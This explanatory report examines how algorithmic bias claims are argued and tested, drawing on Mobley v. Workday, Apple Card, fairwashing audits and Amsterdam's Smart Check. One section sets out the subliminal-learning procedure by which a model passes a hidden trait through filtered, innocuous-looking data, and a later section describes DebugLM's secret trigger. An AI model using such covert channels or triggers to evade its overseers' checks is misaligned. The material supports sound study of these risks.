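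| The data from discovery contain no ages | Lin suggested using graduation year or work experience | Customers' application records |
| The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation | Lin held that causation is a question the applicants share | Results before and after an employer switched a feature on |
| Applicants report the same outcomes whether or not a feature was on | The reports don't compare older and younger applicants | Selection rates by group with the feature on and off |

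The features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday is right that a bias in one feature is weak evidence about the others if they learned from different data. But this may be a reason to create a separate class for each feature rather than to reject every class.

The plaintiffs' theory about training data helped Mobley get past dismissal by explaining how software might learn to reject people like him. But it also creates a difficulty, because if a model learns from each employer's own workforce, its bias should vary between employers. An employer with mostly older staff might end up with a tool that favours older applicants. The plaintiffs can reply that training on current employees is itself the common practice, but they would still need to show its overall effect.

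The missing ages are a serious gap because the age claim depends on comparing older and younger applicants. Graduation year could partly fill it, since Mobley's CV, for example, shows that he graduated in 1995. But Workday says that Mobley and others sometimes left out signs of their age, so an analysis based on graduation year would miss some applications. It could also misclassify people who studied later in life. The plaintiffs would need enough customer records to check how much these errors matter.

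The lack of an expert opinion on causation may be harder to overcome. Even a clear disparity could come from recruiters' decisions or from the jobs people chose to apply for. Lin has held that causation is suitable for common proof, but the plaintiffs still need a way to prove it.

Workday's comparison of employers seems to be a strong test of causation. Workday says the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If applicants receive just as many rejections without the AI, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that the AI caused them. This weakens the inference that Lin accepted in 2024.

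But similar outcomes for the plaintiffs don't rule out a disparity. Suppose these are the shares of applicants who advance:

| | Under forty | Forty and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Feature off | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |

Most older applicants would report a rejection whether the feature was on (79%) or off (73%). Their statements would sound much the same, even though the gap between the age groups was three times as large with the feature on. Statements from people who joined a lawsuit because of their rejections would probably be even more alike. An expert would also need the results for younger applicants to detect the difference.

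Comparing one employer before and after it turned on a feature would be better than comparing different employers, provided the jobs and applicants stayed similar.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age collective. The screening process that the court outlined in August 2025 checked whether a person had applied to an employer that used the AI features, which doesn't prove that the AI assessed that person's application. Decision logs could show whether it did. In 2025 Workday confirmed that it could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score with the customer's consent.

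Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could pursue their claims individually, but each would still need data on many other applicants to prove a disparity.

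## Which provenance arguments answer an accusation

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the two sides disagree about what the software learned from and which applicants it assessed. Similar arguments come up in most bias disputes, and each usually proves less than the person making it claims.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From the accused** | | | |
| The protected attribute was not an input | A full list of inputs | The system didn't use the attribute directly | Other inputs reveal it |
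| The training data was balanced | Counts by group and label, after filtering | The model saw enough of each group | The labels are skewed |
| The data contains nothing biased | The search method, and the origin of the data | The search found no visible bias | The fault is in the label, in missing data or in a hidden signal |
| The disparity reflects real differences | A measure of those differences that bias hasn't affected | Part or all of the gap has another explanation | The measure carries past discrimination |
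| The component was not used on this person | That person's decision log | The component didn't score them | It moved other people ahead of them |
| **From the accuser** | | | |
| The data came from a biased source | Proof of use, and a test of its effect | A possible cause | Filtering or later training changed the effect |
| The developer used a known bad dataset | The version, the part used and the purpose | The developer had reason to check | The flaw doesn't matter for this task |
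| The developer won't disclose its data | A specific request and a refusal | Outsiders can't check the developer's account | The developer has a lawful reason to refuse |

### When the protected attribute was not an input

A complete list of a tool's inputs can answer the claim that it looks up people's age and marks them down for it, but not a claim of disparate impact. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a hiring process can be illegal because of its results, even if it never uses the protected attribute.

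Suppose an employer trains a tool on its managers' past decisions about 100 younger and 100 older applicants, who were equally good. The managers hired 60 of the younger applicants and 30 of the older ones. The developer deletes age but keeps a field that shows whether someone graduated before 2000:

| | Younger people hired | Older people hired | Everyone hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated before 2000 | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 33 of 100 |
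| Graduated later | 54 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 57 of 100 |

The managers ignored graduation year, since they hired 60% of younger people and 30% of older people in both rows. But the tool uses only the last column, so it scores earlier graduates at 33% and later ones at 57%. The average score is then 54.6% for younger people and 35.4% for older people. A tool given everyone's age would have had a gap of 30 points, and deleting age reduced the gap only to 19.2 points.

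When past decisions depended only on group membership, as here, the surviving gap is

$$\text{gap without the attribute} = \rho^2 \times \text{gap with it},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the attribute and the proxy, 0.8 in this example. With several inputs, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of the variation in group membership that they predict together. Many weak proxies can therefore do as much damage as one strong one.

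A cut-off can widen the disparity. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50%, it will interview 90 of the younger applicants and 10 of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.11, compared with 0.50 for the managers.

A developer can strengthen its argument by training a second model to guess people's age group from the tool's inputs. If the guesses are no better than chance, the inputs probably don't contain a proxy for age. If the guesses are good, the tool may or may not be using that information, and the developer needs to compare selection rates by age. Both tests require knowing some people's ages, so a developer that has deleted age from all its records can't use them to defend itself.

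### When the training data was balanced

Balanced data is a good answer to the complaint that a model makes more mistakes about a group because it was trained on too few examples of that group. It does little to answer a complaint about skewed labels. If a dataset contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and managers rated 600 of the men and 400 of the women as "strong", a model trained on those ratings can learn to prefer men.

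The developer should therefore report the counts for each combination of group and label in the data that the model finally trained on. In the hospital example, the developer might have bought equal numbers of CVs from older and younger people, then deleted most of the older people's by applying its two-page limit. Even balancing the labels may not be enough, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found with image models.

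### When the data looks clean

A developer may search its training data for slurs and stereotypes and find none. The strength of this evidence depends on what the developer searched for and how much of the data the search covered. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness would have passed such a search, because its records were accurate. A dataset that leaves out a group would also pass, because it contains nothing offensive.

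Data written by another AI model raises a less obvious problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
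3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often outputs "cat". In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), it did so 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists.

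The instruction about cats must slightly change which numbers the teacher picks. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether a reader could recognise a meaning in that change, such as more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, which should have drowned out meaningful links. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. The signal therefore probably comes largely from accidental connections inside the model, and a person reading the numbers would have nothing to notice.

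Researchers disagree about when this happens, but four conditions seem to matter:

- **Training method.** The 87% came from LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. Training all the parameters on the same lists gave 3%. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that full training can also transfer the preference, but needs far more data.
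- **Related models.** Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that teacher and student must start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this isn't strictly necessary. When both were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and data order, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.
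- **Matching instructions.** Nief and colleagues trained a student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With an empty prompt the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. A test with the wrong settings could miss the trait.
- **Type of trait.** *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic procedure worked in only one of four models, and failed for complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans".

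Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that three model families scored higher on social bias after training on text screened for references to the groups concerned.

If people wrote all of a tool's training data, these findings do little to support an accusation. If another model wrote or graded the examples, searching them and finding nothing suspicious is a weak defence. The developer should say which model it used, what instructions it gave, whether that model is related to its own, and whether anyone tested it for the same bias. It can also retrain its tool on examples from a different model and see whether the disparity changes. Hadley and Gultepe detected some hidden signals by calculating how the data would change the original model's parameters, but they report this only for teacher models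 whose internal activity they had altered directly.

An accuser can't simply cite subliminal learning as the cause either, because none of these studies traced a disparity in a deployed hiring or lending tool to it.

### Real differences and the Apple Card investigation

A lender or employer accused of bias may accept that outcomes differ between groups but argue that the groups also differ in something relevant, such as their record of repaying debts. This argument is strongest when the gap disappears among people who are alike in that respect. If the gap only shrinks, say from ten percentage points to four, the accused organization still has to explain the remaining difference.

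New York's financial regulator reached a conclusion of this kind about Apple Card. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

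The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. The regulator read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression to compare outcomes for men and women while holding other recorded factors constant, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

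The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, using factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, and in some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

The report did criticise how the bank and Apple treated customers. An Apple Card agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and customers had to wait six months to appeal against a credit limit. The regulator blamed a rushed launch for some of this. US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so the bank had no legal duty to give the couple the explanation that might have ended the dispute.

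The investigation is good evidence that the bank didn't treat similar applicants differently because of their sex. But outsiders can't check the analysis because the report doesn't list the variables or give the size of any remaining gap. It also doesn't give average limits for men and women, so readers can't tell how large a difference the credit characteristics explained.

The regression also couldn't show whether those characteristics were fair. The regulator warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions. For example, payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, don't usually report repaid loans to credit bureaus, but unpaid ones often appear on people's records. Two equally reliable borrowers can therefore have different scores because they used different kinds of lender.

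Lenders can create the difference in default rates that they later measure. The report cites a 2012 settlement by Wells Fargo, after investigators found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers to subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Similarly qualified people are more likely to default on subprime loans than on better ones. The data would correctly record who defaulted, but a model trained on it would wrongly attribute the effect of the loans to the borrowers.

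The complaint against Apple Card was reasonable, since the couples couldn't see each other's credit files as the bank did. But comparing spouses' credit limits couldn't show discrimination on its own, and the bank didn't admit discrimination by raising the wives' limits.

### When the component was not used on this person

The most direct defence on the list is that the accused feature wasn't used in the decision, and one log entry may be enough to prove it. If an employer rejected someone in May and switched on a screening feature in June, the feature didn't reject them. The log should record which features were on and whether the system scored that person. A general statement that the employer "rarely uses" the feature is much weaker.

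The argument can still mislead if the tool affects people by ranking them. Suppose 300 people apply and a recruiter reads down a ranked list until they have enough candidates to interview. The software never rejects the person in 200th place, but the recruiter stops before reaching their application. A tool that searches for promising past applicants can have the same effect on someone it never shows the recruiter. To rule this out, the employer needs the log of what the recruiter saw as well as the applicant's own entry.

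Some employers go further and argue that the software, not the company, made the decision. Connecticut has not allowed this defence since 1 October 2026. Under the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), using an automated tool for employment decisions "shall not be a defense" to a complaint that an employer or its agent discriminated in hiring, dismissal, pay or working conditions. The governor signed the act on 27 May, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026).

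The provision covers tools whose output, such as a score or ranking, "meaningfully alters" the result. It doesn't make the use of such a tool discriminatory, and its wording doesn't seem to stop an employer from proving that the tool never assessed the applicant. The state's human-rights commission or a court "may consider" an employer's bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Good testing may help an employer, but the act doesn't guarantee this. A test that found a gap could hurt the employer's case if the employer did nothing about it.

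### Biased sources and known bad datasets

Accusers often infer a system's behaviour from the source of its data. They argue, for example, that a tool that learned from prejudiced managers' ratings must be prejudiced too. This argument can be enough to start an investigation, and a similar one helped Mobley's case survive. But it doesn't prove that the tool is biased, or even show which group it would favour. In the name-swap tests by Karvonen and Marks and by Gao and colleagues, most gaps were the reverse of what decades of hiring discrimination would suggest.

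The Apple Card case is another reason for caution. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that lenders test new models on past lending data, which may contain old biases, but its analysis found no violation in this case. An accuser therefore needs to show that the source was in the final training data, that the system has a disparity in the expected direction, and ideally that the disparity shrinks when the developer removes or corrects the suspect records.

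An argument is more specific if it names a dataset with a published flaw, such as LAION-400M, whose gender patterns predict much of the bias in related image models. But a dataset's name is little evidence of how a developer used it. The developer may have used only a small part, filtered out the problem or used a corrected version. It may also have used the data only for testing, in which case the flaw could have hidden a disparity but not caused it.

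The flaw must also matter for the task. The household incomes in the Adult dataset matter a great deal for a model that estimates personal earnings, but perhaps not for one that only learns how age relates to education. If the flaw was well known before the developer trained its model, the accuser can fairly ask what the developer did to check for it, and a documented check that found no effect is a good answer.

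### When the developer won't disclose its data

A refusal to disclose is weak evidence of bias, since developers with fair systems have trade secrets too. From October 2027, Connecticut's act will require employers to tell applicants which categories of personal data a tool will use and where the data came from. Employers may still withhold trade secrets, but they must say that they are doing so and on what basis. With that notice, an applicant at least knows what to ask a court or regulator for.

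Whether a refusal to disclose counts against a company also depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the Netherlands, Meta's failure to explain its algorithm counted against it, but in a US disparate-impact case the plaintiff must first prove the disparity, and Workday could keep its bias tests privileged.

Whatever the law says about disclosure, a developer that withholds its data can't expect others to accept claims about that data in its defence. "Our training data was balanced, but you can't see it" is only an assertion. A refusal is more suspicious when the request was narrow, such as for a count of the CVs that a filter removed.

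### Selective disclosure

Partial disclosure can be more misleading than none, because the company chooses what a reviewer sees. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that explanations can mislead in this way. They found short lists of rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked much fairer than the model.

An explanation can agree with a model on most decisions and still conceal a disparity in the model's approval rates. Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 people in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. To explain the model, the lender publishes a simple set of rules that agrees with it on 950 of the 1,000 decisions, or 95%. In all 50 disagreements, the model rejected someone in group B whom the rules would approve. The rules therefore approve 250 people in group B, and their impact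 ratio is 0.83, which passes.

A reviewer can detect this by checking agreement separately for each group, which here is 100% for A and 90% for B. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) suggests that low agreement in particular subgroups may be a clue, but warns that misleading explanations can also match decisions about people they weren't designed for. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation produced after the fact can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. It is safer to measure the disparity in the model's own decisions and use the explanation only for ideas about its cause.

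Companies can also choose which records to hand over. Lafargue and colleagues describe how a regulator with access to the full dataset can test a company's sample. The regulator draws many random samples of the same size and measures how far each one differs from the full data. If the company's sample differs more than 95% of the random ones do, it probably isn't representative.

Selectively chosen records are hard to detect in a small sample. If a screening tool advanced 30% of group A and 21% of group B, the company could submit records for 40 people from group B, 12 of whom advanced, to make that group's rate look like 30%. About one in ten random samples of that size would include at least 12 people who advanced, so the regulator couldn't call the sample suspicious. It is better for the reviewer to choose the records. If that isn't possible, the company should at least hand over every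 decision from a period the reviewer picks.

In a live test, the company may recognise the auditor's questions and answer them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers it would have to change. Write $d$ for the true gap in selection rates, $\varepsilon$ for the largest gap that the auditor allows and $n_{\min}$ for the number of test cases from the smaller group. The company must change at least

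$$m = (|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up. With 200 cases from each group, it can hide one percentage point of excess disparity by changing two answers out of 400.

The auditor can include some cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company can't tell which these are, the chance of catching at least one changed answer with $k$ of them among $n$ cases is

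$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 20 such cases, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching two changed answers, but a 64% chance of catching the 20 changes needed to hide a ten-point excess. Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of cases while encryption hides which answers the auditor will read. The company would then have to change many more answers to be confident of passing.

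As a real example of this risk, Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public library, and repeatedly deleted the adverts those searches would find. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to check every advertiser. The case didn't concern discrimination, but a company could do the same with searches for biased job adverts.

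An auditor who relies on a single source controlled by the company can't detect manipulated answers if they are consistent with each other. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, recommend comparing that source with a second one, such as what ordinary users see. The two needn't match perfectly. In a simulation on the Adult dataset, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy and still detected manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 of its 750 queries for the comparison.

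The auditor needs to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest company, and must get that figure independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that if the company supplies it, the company can overstate the normal error rate and pass off its changed answers as noise.

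## Fixing the cause and keeping records for the next complaint

The remedy for a disparity depends largely on its cause. Adding pictures of women improved the smile detector, but adding patient records would not have helped the hospital software that predicted cost, because every new record would have had the same unsuitable label.

| Diagnosed cause | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect more and retrain | The new examples have skewed labels |
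| Skewed labels from one source | Correct them, drop them or give them less weight | Other records teach the model the same pattern |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | Predict something else | Nobody has recorded anything better |
| The cut-off | Move it | Users miss the lost results and move it back, as UK police chiefs did |
| Hidden instructions | Rewrite them | The new instructions introduce another bias |
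| People relying too much on the output | Limit what they may use it for | Nobody checks whether they comply |
| Unknown, or no fix works | Withdraw the system | The process that replaces it is also biased |

Some remedies can start before anyone knows the cause, such as stopping a disputed hiring tool from rejecting applicants during the investigation. Others may be unlawful. In US hiring, for example, Title VII bars employers from closing a gap between groups by setting different test cut-offs for different races or sexes.

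### Why a successful fix doesn't prove the cause

If a developer corrects the suspected fault and the gap closes, the diagnosis becomes more likely. But some repairs close a gap whatever produced it. One is reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. A record from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

Take the managers who rated 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women as "strong":

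| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men rated strong | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Men rated weak | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Women rated strong | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Women rated weak | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

The weights are the same whether the managers were prejudiced or the women in this sample really did worse. The instructions for *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, include an example using the Adult dataset, where the share of women with a high income is 19.7 percentage points below the share of men. Reweighting brings the difference close to zero but doesn't correct the fault in the dataset, which records household income instead of personal income.

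The same caution applies to *FairFLRep* (2025), which repairs a trained neural network by adjusting selected parameters without retraining. If the gap shrinks afterwards, those parameters affect it, but the result doesn't show which data or design choice set their values. To test the managers' ratings, a developer could ask new raters to grade the same work without knowing who did it, then retrain on their grades.

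*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers generally check a fix by recalculating the bias metrics. A better score on old data doesn't guarantee a better result for new applicants, as Amsterdam discovered.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department built Smart Check to choose which benefit applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so the city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a real problem. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

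The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

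| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Dutch applicants did worse by the second measure.

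The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) offers a possible explanation. It uses a model of police searches to prove that an algorithm trained only on people whom biased officers searched can reverse the officers' bias. If caseworkers investigate women on weaker suspicion, they find fewer problems per woman investigated, and a model trained on those cases learns to rate women as low-risk. This fits Amsterdam's results, but nobody has tested it there.

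To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Non-Western applicants with real problems counted for less and those without counted for more, and the city did the reverse for Western applicants. Wrong flags then became about equally common in the two groups, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. This table shows who received more wrong flags at each stage:

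| | Caseworkers | Original model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |
| Parenthood | No figure | Parents | Parents, by more | Parents |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports later found that the city hadn't checked the results for parents. Reweighting had also widened the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

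Accounts of the pilot's overall performance conflict. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the journalists' main story, reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the right ones. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam describes fewer wrong flags and an "inconclusive" bias analysis. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

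The reason the bias reversed is unknown. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low for real applicants. That would explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may partly explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women gives a $z$ of 1.4, which is not statistically significant. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, $z$ is 2.1, which is just significant.

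In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the team couldn't rule out discrimination but wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

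Critics thought the city should never have started the experiment. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had called for an end to it, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background. He also objected to judging people by others' past behaviour.

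Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city was right to withdraw Smart Check, because the pilot had not shown that the model was fair or clearly more effective. But this removed only the model's disparity, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias among caseworkers.

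### Checking a repair

A developer should choose the measures and the largest acceptable gap before testing a repair. The test itself should cover more than the original complaint:

- **New cases.** Use applications that arrived after the developer designed the repair.
- **Every group with usable data.** Amsterdam would have found the gap for parents this way.
- **Combinations of traits.** Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of non-Dutch men and 10% of non-Dutch women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 15% for each sex and each nationality, and separate comparisons miss the problem.
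- **Several random seeds.** One retrained model may look fair by luck.
- **A date for the next check.** The developer should also repeat the check whenever the model, cut-off or applicants change.

The check should include error rates as well as selection rates, because they respond differently when the applicant pool changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies the case where the base rate changes within each group, but people in that group with the same true outcome look the same to the model as before. Error rates among people with the same outcome then stay fixed, while some other fairness measures can drift.

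Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, can change even when the model doesn't, because it depends on how common real problems are. Suppose a model flags 20% of the blameless applicants in group A and 25% in group B. If half of group A and 60% of group B have real problems, 10% of all applicants in each group are wrongly flagged. If problems fall to 10% in each group, the figures become 18% and 22.5%. This probably doesn't explain the reversal in Amsterdam. Judging by the original figures, real problems were more common among non-Dutch applicants, so a general fall would have increased wrong flags more in that group.

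Software can repeat some of these checks automatically. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two popular free toolkits test a model only at a single point in time, while Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias at regular intervals. Clarify sends an alert when the confidence interval for a period falls entirely outside an allowed range. This rule can miss a small, persistent gap. If the limit is 5 points and the gap is 7 points every month, give or take 4, no single month triggers an alert. The paper's alternative adds up the excess over time, so at 2 points a month, an alarm set at 10 would go off in the fifth month.

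Tracking only a system's inputs is not enough to catch bias. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a medical system that may go live only if the gaps between groups in selection and error rates are at most 5 points. After release, a daily check triggers retraining if the distribution of the data has shifted too far. A change confined to a small group might not trigger retraining, and each retrained model would need its own bias test.

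### Records to keep at the time of each decision

Amsterdam was unusually open and well organised, yet it could not fully reproduce its own results when Lighthouse Reports asked it to. The city couldn't recreate the split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were much the same, but in a lawsuit the other side would emphasise the discrepancy.

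Old summaries are not enough to test a later bias complaint. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, was last edited in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still includes the city's earlier finding that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive trait, but it omits the pilot's results.

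An organisation should save these records when it makes each decision:

| Record | Why it is hard to rebuild later |
|---|---|
| Model version, with a working copy | The developer may replace or delete the model |
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | People's addresses, incomes and benefits change |
| Score or full answer | A rerun may give another result, especially with a language model |
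| Cut-off, active features and hidden instructions | Customers and developers change them |
| What the human user saw and did, and when | People forget, and may later give a different reason |
| A lawful means of comparing groups | Rejected people may not answer questions afterwards |

The minimum retention periods set by law may be too short, so an organisation that receives a complaint should immediately stop deleting the relevant records.

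Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, especially where they include ethnicity or health. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data-protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting data on the traits it needs to compare groups. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains.

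Without records, however, a person can't show that the system treated them unfairly. To limit the risk of keeping records, the organisation can save only the inputs that the model used, store group data separately, and set a deletion date. Outsiders don't need to see individual records to check for a disparity. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists sent their tests to Amsterdam, where officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, so in a dispute an independent body should run the tests. A national statistics office might be suitable, because it already holds data on the population. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites a follow-up study in which Statistics Netherlands and the non-profit Algorithm Audit examined checks on a student grant.

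### Recording provenance during training

Decision records show what a system did, but not which training data caused that behavior. Two projects from 2026 try to record that link during training.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a language model to name its own sources. They give each dataset a tag and show the model every example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a secret trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises

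$$L = L_{\text{standard}} + \beta L_{\text{debug}},$$

where the two terms measure the model's errors on the two forms and $\beta$ sets how much the second counts. A developer can later add the trigger to any question and read the tag that follows the answer.

The team tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters each and five very different datasets, including medical advice and questions about invented authors. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time, but a separate, smaller model given only the finished answers scored 98–99%. A correct tag may therefore show which dataset an answer resembles, not which one caused it. When the team limited answers to a single letter, DebugLM did better than the outside methods, but it also had the question, while they had only the letter.

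Mo and colleagues mention bias detection as a possible use of DebugLM, but didn't test it. Each tag describes a single answer, so tags may not explain a difference between two answers. If a hiring model gives a man's CV 80 and the same CV with a woman's name 70, and tags both with the same office's ratings, the tags don't explain the ten-point gap. DebugLM can also make a model refuse requests related to a chosen dataset, but in a hiring tool this would create a new problem if some applicants didn't get scored. Adding DebugLM to a finished model requires further training.

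*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead reduces the computation needed for attribution. Methods such as TRAK usually go through the training data again after training to calculate the slopes (gradients) that describe how each example pulls on the parameters. Training already calculates these slopes but discards them. Traceprop compresses and saves them during training, along with the file and row each example came from. It also saves the statistics needed to approximate the Hessian, the table used in influence functions. An investigator can then compare a disputed output with the saved slopes.

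This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool, LogIX. At 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. On a small model, Traceprop predicted the effects of retraining on different subsets of the data about as well as LogIX did. On a larger, pre-trained model, neither gave a usable signal. Traceprop's approach was also no better at finding mislabelled examples than ranking all examples by the size of their slope.

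Nautiyal also used the COMPAS data, but to identify the source table behind a prediction rather than to explain why error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The table Traceprop ranked first was correct 63% of the time on average, compared with 47% for a simpler method.

Neither project has explained a disparity between groups. Traceprop is closer to doing so, because an investigator could compare its saved slopes with the slope of the disputed gap, as with influence functions. The result would still be an estimate, which the investigator would need to check with a removal test. For that test, the developer also needs to keep the training data, code, settings and random seeds.
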